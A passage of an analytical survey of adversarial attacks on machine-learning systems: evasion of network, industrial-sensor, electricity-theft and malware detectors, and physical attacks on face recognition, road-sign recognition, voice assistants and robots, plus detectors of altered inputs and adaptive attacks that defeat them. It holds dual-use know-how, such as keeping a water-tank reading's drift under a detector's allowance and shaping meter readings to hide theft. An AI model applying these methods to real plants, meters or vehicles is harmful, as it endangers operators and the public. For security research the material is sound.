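NetDiffuser's stronger result is that it evades detectors. On UNSW-NB15, an older detector called Artifact distinguished FGSM flows from real ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.9985 where 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.5021 against NetDiffuser.

It is less certain that the altered flows could exist. Kumar and colleagues compared them statistically with real flows and inspected a sample by hand, but they don't report building any packets. Correlation is also a weak test of logical dependence. The smallest packet in a flow can never be larger than the average packet, however weakly the two sizes correlate. The paper's distance formula gives the largest possible distance, 2, to two features that move in exactly opposite directions, so the method treats them as the least related. Duration and packets per second can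 behave in roughly this way.

### Sensor readings that must agree over time

In a factory or waterworks, the constraints come from physics. An anomaly detector there typically learns how the plant normally behaves, predicts each reading or reconstructs it from the others, and raises an alarm if the actual readings differ too much. Unlike a classifier, it needs no examples of attacks. Its score is the reconstruction error, which an attacker has to keep low.

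Attackers can use gradients to alter network traffic and sensor readings. Ennaji and colleagues describe an attack on KitNET, a detector made of several small neural networks that each reconstruct part of the network traffic. Costa and colleagues used FGSM to change the input so that the reconstruction error fell. Ennaji and colleagues also describe work on industrial control systems by Anthi and colleagues, who used JSMA to create adversarial examples against a neural network and then tested them on detectors based on decision trees. Ennaji and colleagues object that both attacks ignored how the features depend on each other. This objection is especially serious in a physical plant, because readings there also depend on earlier readings.

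A water tank shows what the attacker has to hold together. The level h changes with the flow in and out:

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + (inflow − outflow) / area.

Suppose a tank has an area of 10 m², and 0.5 m³ of water flows in each minute while 0.3 m³ flows out, so the level rises by 2 cm a minute. An attacker who wants the tank to overflow unnoticed might freeze the level reading, but the gap between that reading and the level calculated from the flow meters then grows by 2 cm every minute. To hide this, the attacker can also report an inflow of 0.3 m³ a minute. The pump that supplies the tank then appears to be moving more water than arrives, so the attacker has to falsify the pump's readings too, and then those of whatever feeds the pump. Replaying yesterday's readings for one sensor creates similar mismatches unless yesterday's conditions match today's. A perfectly frozen reading is also suspicious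 because real sensor readings fluctuate.

A patient attacker can instead stay within the detector's tolerance. Many detectors add up small errors so that a persistent one eventually triggers an alarm:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + |error| − b), with an alarm when S exceeds a threshold.

The allowance b prevents ordinary noise from adding up in S. If b is 0.2 cm a minute, the attacker can make the reported level drift below the real level by 0.15 cm a minute and, ignoring noise, S stays at zero. The controller acts on the reported level and lets in slightly more water to keep it constant. After ten hours the display still looks normal, but the real level is 90 cm too high.

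The controller's response helps the attacker but also leaves evidence. Over those ten hours, the flow meters record 9 m³ more water entering than leaving, with no rise in the reported level to explain it. If 300 m³ passed through, meters accurate to 1% would reveal the discrepancy, but meters accurate to 5% might not. The attack's success therefore depends on how long a period the defender checks, as well as on the model. A test that alters one reading at a time and counts misclassifications covers neither the controller's response nor the discrepancy that builds up over time.

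### Electricity meters

Electricity theft turns the usual attack around. The attacker is a customer who wants the meter to report as little consumption as possible, so a small perturbation would defeat the purpose. If xₜ is the real consumption in each half hour and x′ₜ is what the meter reports, the thief's problem is to

minimise Σ x′ₜ, subject to 0 ≤ x′ₜ ≤ xₜ and the detector labelling x′ as honest.

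The success of an attack on an electricity-theft detector is measured by how much electricity goes unpaid, so robust accuracy within an L∞ budget is a poor guide to it. A detector could resist every change of up to 5% and still accept a consumption profile that is 60% too low.

The thief has to preserve the patterns the detector has learned. Halving every reading keeps the daily pattern, with its evening peak and the steady load of the fridge, but produces a sudden drop on the day the theft begins. Reducing the readings by a further 1% each week avoids that drop, and after a year the meter reports about 41% less than the household uses. The altered readings should also vary with weather and holidays as the household's use normally does.

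A model's ability to detect theft depends heavily on the examples of theft in its training data. If researchers made those examples by multiplying genuine readings by a fixed fraction, the model may learn to recognise only that method, and its detection rate will not hold for thieves who use a different one.

It is harder to fool a check that compares the electricity a transformer supplies with the total that household meters report. Suppose a transformer supplies 50 homes that each use 12 kWh a day, or 600 kWh in total. If one home hides half its use, the gap is 6 kWh, or 1%, which could be mistaken for ordinary cable losses. If ten homes do it, the gap is 60 kWh, or 10%, and the utility will know that something is wrong, though not which homes are responsible. To hide the gap, the thieves would need to tamper with the utility's own meter at the transformer.

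### Malware that still has to run

Program files are even harder to alter than network traffic, because changing one byte can stop a program from running. Attackers therefore look for parts of the file where the contents don't matter. In *Make your IoT environments robust against adversarial machine learning malware threats*, Haddadpajouh and Dehghantanha used code caves, which are unused space inside a file. Guided by FGSM, they filled caves of roughly 256 to 512 bytes in Linux programs for IoT devices. This reduced the accuracy of MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, from 99% to 82%.

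They chose the part of the file that stores a program's data because they reasoned that changes there rarely affect how the program works. But a run of zeros in that part may be a variable that the program expects to start at zero, and they don't report testing whether the altered files still ran. Their evasion rates are also hard to interpret because the text gives 24% for random insertions and 16% for deterministic ones, while the table assigns the same figures to two different detectors.

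### Old recordings and shared training data

NSL-KDD derives from traffic that researchers generated on a simulated network in 1998, before today's kinds of IoT devices existed. Grini and colleagues can still use it to show that standard attacks break protocol rules, because the relevant TCP rules have changed little. However, the dataset is a poor basis for estimating how vulnerable a modern building's detector is.

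Newer data sets have other faults. Nassiri and colleagues found that about 41% of the rows in N-BaIoT were exact duplicates, so a careless split puts the same row in both training and test data. A single feature also separated normal from malicious traffic with 98.9% accuracy, which is probably a shortcut specific to the data set. They removed the duplicates and that feature before testing. Kumar and colleagues used equal numbers of normal and malicious flows in two of their three data sets. Nearly all traffic on a real network is normal, so their accuracy figures understate the trouble a filter's false alarms would cause there.

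The black-box label may also understate what the attacker knew. Debicha and colleagues gave half of each dataset to the defender and half to the attacker. The attacker never saw the defender's records, but both halves came from the same laboratory, devices and attack tools. A real outsider would have to imitate the target's network from public information, and would probably build a worse surrogate. Ennaji and colleagues similarly object that attackers in this field's studies often have training data or unlimited queries they would lack in practice.

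These designs are good at finding weaknesses. If a slightly longer flow fools a detector in the laboratory, its designers learn that it depends too much on duration, but not how often an intruder would succeed. Measuring that would require sending the altered packets across a working network, letting the exporter calculate the features, and confirming that the attack still does its damage. Nassiri and colleagues point to one method, PLAA, that at least starts from the packets and tries to keep the flow valid and its malicious purpose intact.

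## Altered objects and sounds

An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign doesn't control the pixel values that reach a car's model, because a moving camera photographs the sticker in varying light and software crops and resizes the picture before the model classifies it. The perturbation has to work despite these changes.

Printing and scanning can change a picture far more than a typical perturbation does. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) fooled face recognition networks by changing each pixel of the face in a photograph by 1.7 on average. When they printed and scanned a perturbation, the average error was 22.9 per pixel, over 13 times as much.

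Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list further difficulties. The distance and angle between a car and a sign change constantly, the attacker can't alter the background, and a camera may not register very faint changes. Sounds have similar problems, and *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) lists background noise, room echoes and the weakening of sound as it travels through air.

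### Optimising over many conditions

Attackers deal with this by simulating the conditions while they compute the perturbation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called their version Expectation Over Transformation. Let τ stand for one set of conditions, such as a rotation of 20°, slightly dimmer light and some camera noise. If the attacker shows x′, the model receives τ(x′). The attacker looks for the x′ that maximises

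E[log P(t | τ(x′))] − λ · E[d(τ(x′), τ(x))].

P(t | τ(x′)) is the probability the model assigns to the target category t, d measures the visible difference from the original, and λ sets the weight of that difference. E is the average over randomly drawn conditions. At each step, the attacker draws a batch of conditions, averages the gradients and adjusts x′.

Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities gives higher scores to perturbations that work in every condition. Suppose pattern A gives the target category a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.05 from the side, while pattern B gives it 0.5 from both. A's average probability is slightly higher, at 0.52, but B is chosen because its average logarithm is −0.69, compared with −1.50 for A.

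Athalye and colleagues used the method to colour the surfaces of a 3D-printed turtle and a 3D-printed baseball, and photographed each from 100 viewpoints. A standard image network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82% of the photographs and the baseball as an espresso in 59%. It recognised ordinary prints of both objects every time.

A perturbation generally has to be larger to survive more conditions, such as movement and rescaling as well as rotation. The attacker also has to guess which conditions matter, because the simulation can't include everything that happens in the physical world.

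For sound, the simulated conditions are rooms. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) describes an attack that randomly selects room impulse responses while computing the perturbation. Each response records how one room reflects a short sound.

### Patterned glasses at an indoor camera

Sharif and colleagues limited the pattern in their physical attack to the front of a pair of glasses, which covered about 6% of the image. They optimised the pattern over many photographs of the wearer, shifted and tilted the frames slightly at each step, and penalised abrupt colour changes and colours that their printer couldn't reproduce. They then printed the pattern on photo paper for about 22 cents and stuck it to real frames.

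Three of the researchers wore the glasses in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera and with a neutral expression. The team considered these conditions realistic for indoor access control, so the test is a fair model of the office building's entry camera. They attacked two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143, and knew the parameters of both.

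The networks failed to recognise the wearers in 80% to 100% of the photographs, though one wearer needed larger frames to fool one of the networks. How often the wearers were mistaken for a particular person depended heavily on who that person was. With randomly assigned targets, four of the six attempts succeeded in 88% to 100% of the photographs, and the other two in only about 16%.

An operator can make impersonation harder by rejecting matches below a confidence threshold. Sharif and colleagues set thresholds at which the networks still accepted about 92% of genuine matches. At those thresholds, the six impersonation attempts had success rates of 100%, 100%, 75%, 48%, 0% and 0%. Attackers and targets were paired at random, so an intruder who could choose the easiest target among the enrolled people would probably succeed more often.

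But the intruder would also need the camera's model or a good surrogate. Sharif and colleagues fooled Face++, a commercial face recognition service, without knowing how its model worked, using between 25 and 134 queries on average for each pairing. They did this by editing image files and never tested those glasses on a face. Randomly coloured glasses also sometimes stopped Face++ from recognising someone, so a failure to recognise a wearer isn't always evidence of a carefully designed perturbation.

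### Stickers on a stop sign

Conditions vary much more outdoors, so Eykholt and colleagues optimised their perturbations over real photographs of road signs at different distances and angles and in different light, as well as over simulated changes. They first computed a perturbation over the whole sign, using a penalty that favoured changing few pixels, to find where changes had the most effect. They then computed black and white stickers for those areas.

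Researchers trained a network to distinguish 17 American road signs, which it did with 91% accuracy, and then put stickers on a real stop sign to fool it. They photographed the sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres), and the network classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every photograph. They also filmed the sign from a car travelling at up to 20 mph, and the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the frames they sampled.

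For some of the photographs, the network's top two probabilities were close. At 5 feet and an angle of 45°, for example, it gave "speed limit 45" 37% and "stop" 31%. A different set of stickers, shaped like graffiti lettering, worked from only 10 of the 15 positions, and four of the five failures were at 5 feet.

The test was also easier in some ways than an attack on a real car would be. Eykholt and colleagues knew the network's parameters and cropped every picture by hand so that the sign was framed as it had been during optimisation. When they cropped the pictures semi-randomly instead, the network output the attacker's label in about 70% of cases.

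### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system, but a result on one system is weak evidence about others. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, from best-selling brands in the US. They reproduced three published attacks that keep a recognition model from detecting a sign, including one by Eykholt's group, and computed the perturbations on two public surrogate models. They then drove each car past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs, three times per combination.

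Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, while the original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6% between research models. In both successes, the same car missed an altered stop sign in all three runs. The same attacks failed on that car's recognition of speed limit signs.

Wang and colleagues think that the cars' memory may be a major reason. They showed each car a sign for one or three seconds while it was parked, removed the sign, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it. To make the car display a sign that doesn't exist, it has to work only once. If the approach contains m such moments and the attack succeeds at moment i with probability fᵢ, then

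hiding succeeds with probability f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ, and

a false sign appears with probability 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ).

Over five moments, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each moment has a 59% chance of hiding it at all five. An attack that produces a false sign 20% of the time at each moment has a 67% chance of producing one at least once.

Published success rates usually average over frames, which can make hiding attacks look much stronger than they are. In a white-box test, the attack by Eykholt's group hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames. It worked almost perfectly from 20 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres, where a car would get another chance to recognise the sign. Its estimated success rate was 6.6% after accounting for the car's memory of signs it had already recognised.

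Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed, because the one car that showed no such memory resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the car that was fooled did have a memory. A simpler explanation for many of the failures is that perturbations computed on the surrogate models didn't transfer to the cars' models.

The formulas also treat each moment as independent. In the tests, every combination either succeeded in all three runs or failed in all three, which suggests that many of the factors that decide the outcome stay the same throughout an approach. If so, multiplying the probabilities understates how effective hiding attacks are.

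The cars' speed may also have affected the results. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph, at which a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres. At 30 mph it takes less than 4 seconds, so a car on a real road has fewer chances to recognise the sign. They tested only hiding attacks on the cars. Their more worrying prediction, that false signs are easier to produce than researchers had assumed, is based on calculations and tests on research models.

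### Voice assistants

An audio attack that works when sent as a file can fail when played aloud. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) describes new tests of published attacks on commercial voice systems. Google's and Microsoft's transcription services interpreted most recordings from one attack, Devil's Whisper, as the hidden commands when the recordings arrived as files, but the attack failed when they were played over the air. Other attacks that add noise also failed, even with perturbations about as strong as the original sound (a power level of about 0 dB). The survey suggests that processing inside the devices may remove a perturbation before it reaches the model.

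An attack called SMACK did better, with 4 of its 10 recordings working on a Google Home speaker. It alters qualities of speech such as pitch and rhythm instead of adding noise. Such changes probably survive because a voice assistant must preserve speech to work, but works better when it filters out noise.

Attacks on speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking, show a similar pattern. *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that two earlier methods never succeeded against an Amazon Echo or a Google Home from half a metre away, though the paper's own method often did.

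Stopping a voice assistant from recognizing speech is much easier than making it recognize a chosen command. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) presents perturbations that could protect people's conversations from automatic transcription. When played from a laptop, they succeeded 73% of the time against Google Assistant and 93% against Siri. The test used only ten recordings, each played three times.

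### Robots that follow written instructions

Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which converts camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) disrupted two such models by placing a patterned ball with a radius of 3 cm in the robot's workspace. They optimised the pattern without access to the models' gradients.

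The pattern has 49,152 colour values, too many to test one at a time, so Yang and colleagues changed them all at once. They nudged each value of the pattern P up or down by c at random, ran the task, and ran it again with every nudge reversed. With L as the attacker's loss and Δᵢ as the direction of nudge i (+1 or −1), the estimated slope for that value is

[L(P + cΔ) − L(P − cΔ)] / (2cΔᵢ).

A single estimate is very rough, but the errors tend to cancel over hundreds of steps. During the search, Yang and colleagues also varied the pattern's rotation, size, contrast and brightness.

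Across 13 simulated tasks, the ball lowered average success rates by 31.2% for one model and 39.9% for the other. The attack reportedly also largely carried over to a real two-armed robot. These figures compare runs with the ball to runs without it, so part of the drop could come from having any unfamiliar object on the table.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports a control for this effect, using a different model and a flat patch. The simulated robot failed 23.5% of its tasks with no patch, 39.5% with an ordinary patch, and 86.0% with a patch optimised without knowledge of the model's internals. About a quarter of the extra failures therefore came simply from the presence of a patch.

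Results on real robots are harder to interpret. *AttackVLA* (2025) reports a 42.5% success rate for an earlier patch attack on a real arm, lower than in simulation. In the same experiments, versions of the model trained for a different attack completed only 60% of their tasks under normal conditions. If the 42.5% includes ordinary failures, the patch may have caused very few additional ones.

### Visible changes that look ordinary

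Most of these perturbations are easy to see, so they have to look like something ordinary. Eykholt and colleagues made their stickers resemble graffiti because people are used to seeing vandalised signs.

Researchers have mostly assumed that such disguises work on people. Sharif and colleagues argued that glasses are natural to wear, but they didn't ask anyone whether these particular glasses looked suspicious, and they acknowledged that only a study with human subjects could settle the question. One of the researchers needed larger frames, which covered 10% of the image and were more conspicuous.

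A black sticker on a white letter far exceeds the usual L∞ budgets, even if it covers only a small part of the sign. The attacker is limited by where they can put the sticker and how long it stays there before someone removes it. At the office entrance, a guard could ask the visitor to take off the glasses.

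## Detecting and cleaning altered inputs

Software can check inputs that nobody looks at, such as the readings a building sends to its heating model. It can reject inputs that look altered, or try to remove the perturbation before passing them to the model. Neither approach requires retraining the model, so an operator can add either one to a system that is already running.

Detection and cleaning have both often failed against attackers who know about them. The methods below process each input without comparing it with earlier queries.

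### Coarsening the input

Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi proposed feature squeezing in 2017. Adversarial perturbations are usually small and finely tuned, so coarsening the input should destroy them. The detector runs the model on the original input and on a coarser version, and flags the input if the two outputs differ too much. For a photograph, coarsening can mean using fewer brightness levels or blurring each pixel with its neighbours.

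Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues, in *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, adapted the method to sensor data. One version rescales each value x to run from 0 to 1, rounds it to one of 2ᵏ levels and converts it back:

rounded x = round(x · (2ᵏ − 1)) / (2ᵏ − 1).

With k set to 4 bits, a temperature between −10 and 40 °C can take only 16 values, about 3.3 °C apart, so a reading of 19.4 °C is rounded to 20.0. If an attacker has raised the reading to 20.9, it is also rounded to 20.0, which removes the perturbation. If the attacker has raised it to 21.9, it is rounded to 23.3, which is further from the true temperature than the altered reading was. Unaltered readings close to a rounding boundary can jump in the same way.

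To compare the two outputs, Meskini and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(c) · ln(P(c) / P′(c)),

where P(c) is the probability of category c for the original input and P′(c) the probability for the coarser one. They flagged any input with a divergence above 0.1. If the model calls a record 90% likely to be an anomaly, and 80% likely after rounding, the divergence is 0.04 and the record passes. If the second figure is 60%, the divergence is 0.23 and the detector raises an alarm.

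Rounding and binning work on any numerical data. Binning sorts values into intervals that have equal widths or contain equal numbers of records. Blurring suits only images, because neighbouring pixels usually show the same object, while neighbouring columns of a table might hold a price and a duration. The equivalent for a time series is to smooth each column over successive readings, as Meskini and colleagues did with three-second windows. Smoothing is sensible for thermometer readings but makes less sense for records of charging sessions, where the neighbouring row may describe a different customer.

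### Rebuilding the input

The reconstruction error that anomaly detectors use in factories may also reveal adversarial examples. An autoencoder is a neural network that encodes its input, typically in fewer numbers, and then tries to reconstruct the original. A defender can train one on normal data, calculate the error,

r(x) = ‖x − G(E(x))‖²,

where E is the encoding step and G the reconstruction, and flag anything above a threshold. This works for tables and time series as well as images.

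MagNet, which Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen proposed for images in 2017, uses autoencoders to reconstruct each image. It rejects images with a large reconstruction error and passes the reconstructed versions of the rest to the classifier, in the hope that reconstruction removes small perturbations that escaped detection. Carlini and Wagner reported later that year that they could defeat MagNet with only slightly larger perturbations. They didn't need the defender's autoencoders, because perturbations computed on their own copies also worked against the defender's.

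Alasmary, Abusnaina and colleagues, in *Soteria*, applied reconstruction to malware for IoT devices. Their detector works from a program's control flow graph, a map of its blocks of code and the jumps between them:

1. It numbers the blocks in two ways, once mainly by how many connections they have and once by their distance from the start of the program.
2. It takes ten random walks through the graph for each numbering. Each walk has five times as many steps as the program has blocks.
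3. It counts how often certain short sequences of block numbers occur.
4. An autoencoder trained on unaltered programs reconstructs the counts. If the error is more than one standard deviation above the training average for at least half of the walks, the detector flags the program.

To test the detector, Alasmary and colleagues merged each program with another one, so that the graph changed but only the original code ran. The detector caught 97.79% of 30,078 merged programs and wrongly flagged 206 of the unaltered ones (6.16%). All 206 were malware from a single family, and none of the 600 harmless programs was flagged, so the mistakes would have done an operator little harm.

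The detector is sensitive to the choice of threshold. When Alasmary and colleagues set it at the average training error, the detector caught every merged program but also flagged more than 60% of the unaltered ones. When they set it two standard deviations above the average, the detector flagged no programs, merged or unaltered.

The detector also did worse than its overall rate when the malware was merged with a large harmless program, which is the case an attacker would choose. It caught only 85% of these merged programs, and the classifier behind it then labelled 287 of the 2,742 programs harmless, about 10%. The test did not include a search for merged programs that the detector would accept. Alasmary and colleagues argue that the random walks make such a search difficult, because the attacker can't predict which features the system will use. But an attacker with a copy of the detector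 could run it many times on each candidate and keep the ones that usually pass, much as attackers on road signs average over camera angles.

### Measuring the distance from normal data

Other detectors measure directly how far an input lies from normal data. In kernel density estimation, the score of an input x that the model has put in category t is the average of

exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²)

over all training examples s in that category. Here h(x) is the activity in the network's last hidden layer, and σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. A low score means that the input doesn't resemble the other members of its supposed category.

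Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested this method and nine others from seven papers. The method detected their attack on MNIST digits. It failed on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, because 80% of the adversarial examples scored as more typical than the images they came from.

A standard statistical test for whether two datasets come from the same source did no better. It could not distinguish 100 altered digits from normal ones, and it failed on CIFAR-10 even with 10,000 images.

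One detector appeared to work because of a quirk in its test images, the MNIST handwritten digits. It used principal component analysis, which re-expresses each image as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered by how much the images vary along them. Adversarial digits had far larger weights on the last patterns than normal digits did. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the black border around every MNIST digit, where pixels are nearly always exactly zero in normal images but had been changed slightly by the attacks. On CIFAR-10, which has no border, the difference disappeared. An attacker could also avoid changing the border. A column of sensor data that happens to stay at zero throughout a laboratory recording could make a detector look effective for the same reason.

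MANDA, which Wang and colleagues designed in 2021 for network traffic, combines two measurements to detect altered inputs. It estimates an input's category from nearby training data and checks whether the model's prediction matches. It also measures how much the model's confidence varies when the input changes slightly. A simple classifier then labels the input as altered or clean based on both scores.

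Distance-based methods are particularly weak in buildings and factories, where sensors drift and conditions change, so an unaltered reading can end up far from the training data. Meskini and colleagues left purely statistical detectors out of their tests for this reason, and because some of them work only on batches of inputs.

In *Understanding and Detecting Adversarial Examples in IoT Networks*, Danesh, Sapireddy and Rahman (2025) used a distance measure to detect adversarial inputs to an intrusion detector, an autoencoder trained on normal traffic from a network of surveillance cameras. They grouped the activity in each hidden layer into two clusters and recorded the greatest distance from a cluster centre during training. They classified any later input that lay further away as adversarial. The detection rate was 100% in the first hidden layer, 98.6% in the second and 97.2% in the third.

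The attack in this test was easy to detect. It was meant to flood the operator with false alarms by making normal traffic look malicious. This pushed inputs away from normal, where a detector that looks for unusual inputs should catch them. An intruder wants malicious traffic to look normal, and Danesh and colleagues didn't test that case. They also give no false-positive rate for the adversarial detector, so it could have reached 100% while also flagging many unaltered inputs.

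Danesh and colleagues then tried to defeat their own detector by adding noise to the outputs of the hidden layers, and its detection rate fell by almost 100%. But an attacker who can alter those outputs could change the model's answer directly and wouldn't need an adversarial example. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well the detector would withstand altered traffic.

### Training a detector on altered inputs

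A defender can also generate adversarial examples and train a classifier to recognise them. This differs from adversarial training, which teaches the model to give altered inputs their correct labels. The method works for any kind of data. Carlini and Wagner tested three versions. One adds a category for adversarial inputs to the original network, another uses a separate network to tell adversarial inputs from normal ones, and the third attaches a small network to the original's inner layers. All three caught nearly every example from simple attacks such as FGSM.

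Trained detectors tend to recognise the attacks in their training data. Debicha and colleagues put 13 small trained detectors in front of an intrusion detector, but these gave only a modest improvement, even against the attack used to train them. Meskini and colleagues got much better results.

### Six anomaly detectors and four transferred attacks

Meskini and colleagues compared several families of detector on the same data, which few others have done for IoT systems. One of their two data sets describes sessions at electric-vehicle charging stations through six features, including the energy supplied, the fee and the duration. The original records were all normal, so earlier researchers had randomly altered 20% of them and labelled those as anomalies. The other data set comes from a small test installation that imitates a clean room for making semiconductors. It has 11 features, including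 temperature, humidity and air quality. Its anomalies occurred while the sensors were running, and an unsupervised program supplied the labels.

Meskini and colleagues trained six models to find the anomalies. Four, including CatBoost, combine decision trees, and the other two are neural networks. The attacker doesn't know the target model but has its training and test data. The researchers trained one surrogate neural network per data set and computed perturbations on it with PGD and three related methods. MIFGSM carries some of each step's direction over to the next, TIM averages over shifted copies of the input, and DIM varies the input at random. The attacks changed only continuous features and kept each one within its valid range.

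The table gives the share of anomalies that each model still detected under PGD, in per cent.

| Model (Meskini and colleagues) | Charging, no attack | Charging, budget 0.31 | Charging, budget 0.91 | Clean room, no attack | Clean room, budget 0.31 | Clean room, budget 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 92.1 | 68.5 | 50.7 | 97.8 | 85.1 | 75.4 |
| LightGBM | 89.2 | 65.6 | 47.9 | 96.3 | 85.1 | 67.9 |
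| Random forest | 91.0 | 68.2 | 49.9 | 95.5 | 84.3 | 66.4 |
| XGBoost | 90.8 | 68.8 | 50.4 | 97.0 | 81.3 | 67.9 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 92.7 | 79.0 | 61.8 | 58.2 | 56.0 | 49.3 |
| Deep neural network | 72.5 | 60.0 | 49.7 | 47.8 | 48.5 | 47.0 |

CatBoost's detection rate on the charging data fell from 0.92 to 0.51 at the largest budget. MIFGSM and TIM lowered it about as much, while DIM lowered it only to 0.80. Meskini and colleagues note that the attacks hurt the neural networks less than the tree-based models on the clean-room data. This is a weak reason to prefer neural networks, because one of them missed more than half of the anomalies even without an attack. The clean-room figures also change in steps of about 0.75 percentage points, which suggests the test contained only about 134 anomalies.

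The paper's separate table of attack success rates makes the attacks look much milder than the detection rates do. The paper defines the success rate as the share of anomalies that the model misses, so CatBoost's detection rate of 51% implies a success rate of 49%, but the table lists about 8%. The detection rates are therefore safer to use.

Meskini and colleagues then tested how well different methods detected the altered records. One method, Isolation Forest, separates records from each other with random splits and treats those that need few splits as outliers. The reconstruction method used a generative adversarial network (GAN). The table shows F1 scores, with the range across attacks and, for methods that depend on the model they protect, across models.

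| Detector of altered records (Meskini and colleagues) | Charging | Clean room |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 16 levels | 0.09–0.17 | 0.14–0.79 |
| Equal-width binning | 0.12–0.28 | 0.15–0.75 |
| Smoothing over time (Gaussian) | 0.18–0.52 | 0.07–0.17 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.33–0.34 | 0.40–0.42 |
| GAN reconstruction | 0.35–0.36 | 0.28 |
| MANDA | 0.22–0.44 | 0.00–0.57 |
| Neural network trained on altered records | 0.85–0.92 | 0.62–0.66 |
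| CatBoost trained on altered records | 0.93–0.95 | 0.99 |

Most of the methods that need no attack examples did badly. Rounding worked fairly well for XGBoost on the clean-room data (F1 of up to 0.79), as did binning for one of the neural networks. But both were close to useless for other models, and an operator couldn't know in advance which method would work for which model.

The CatBoost detector, by contrast, scored at least 0.93 in every case. It was trained only on small perturbations, with budgets of up to 0.3, and checked a record in less than 0.1 milliseconds. Meskini and colleagues also emphasise that it detected attacks it hadn't been trained on. One version was trained on PGD and TIM, then tested on MIFGSM and DIM as well.

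These four attacks are similar, however. All use gradients from the same surrogate model, and on the clean-room data MIFGSM, PGD and TIM lowered CatBoost's detection rate by exactly the same amount at every budget. Meskini and colleagues acknowledge leaving out attacks that don't use gradients. They also report no rule to keep related features, such as the energy supplied and the fee, consistent with each other, so a trained detector might score well just by noticing mismatches. Most importantly, none of the attacks was designed to evade the detector.

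### Attacks that take the detector into account

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against three attackers, two of them adaptive. The first doesn't know there is a detector. The second knows everything about it, including its parameters. The third knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but has to train a copy on different data.

The attacker who knows everything can fold the detector into the classifier. Suppose the classifier has N categories with raw scores Z₁ to Z_N, and the detector's score D is positive when it considers the input adversarial. Carlini and Wagner added one more category, "adversarial", with the score

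Z_(N+1) = (D + 1) · (largest of Z₁ to Z_N).

Suppose the leading category is "dog" with a score of 10. The extra category scores 15 and wins if D is 0.5, but scores 5 and loses to "dog" if D is −0.5. The attacker now has an ordinary classifier with N + 1 categories, and any perturbed input that it classifies as "dog" also gets past the detector. The usual Carlini-Wagner attack finds such a perturbation without changes.

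The table shows the results for the three trained detectors. The last column gives the average L2 size of the perturbation without and with the detector.

| Detector tested by Carlini and Wagner | Caught, attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it | Perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra category (MNIST) | 98.5% | Always succeeds | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate network (MNIST) | 98% | Always succeeds | 2.05 → 2.31 |
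| Network on inner layers (CIFAR-10) | 81%, with 28% false positives | Defeats it completely | 0.169 → 0.227 |

The third detector had caught 99% of the examples from simple attacks, so detection depended heavily on the choice of attack even when the attack wasn't designed to evade the detector. On CIFAR-10, the extra-category and separate-network detectors caught 70% of the examples only at a false-positive rate of 40%.

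Keeping the detector secret hardly helped. Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker half of the training data and the defender the other half. Against the network with the extra category, perturbations computed on the attacker's copy succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as without the defence, and were 4% larger. A defender who installs a published detector and trains it on ordinary data is in a similar position.

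Kernel density estimation was harder to evade on digits. The attacker had to raise the average perturbation from 2.05 to 3.81, a level people may start to notice.

A failed attack doesn't prove that a defence works. One of the ten detectors switches off random parts of the network, runs it 30 times and flags inputs for which the answers vary. Carlini and Wagner first used an attack that treated detection as an extra category, and the detector still caught 60% of their examples. They found that the formula for that category's score was hampering the attack's search, replaced it with a different formula, and defeated this detector too.

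*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 paper by Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, showed how common this mistake was. They examined nine recently accepted defences against white-box attacks and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. For example, if a defence rounds a temperature of 19.4 °C to 20.0 before the model receives it, a tiny change to the reading has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to follow. But the attacker can run the model with the rounding and ignore it when computing the gradients. For random defences, the attacker averages the gradients over many runs. Such techniques broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

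Researchers then began testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, but many of these attacks were weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry took 13 defences that had been tested this way, all from leading conferences, and defeated every one. No standard attack worked on all of them, so the team had to find the critical part of each defence and target it. Surviving an adaptive attack in the paper that introduces it therefore doesn't prove that a defence works, since researchers testing their own defence have a reason to stop looking for stronger attacks once it survives.

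### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

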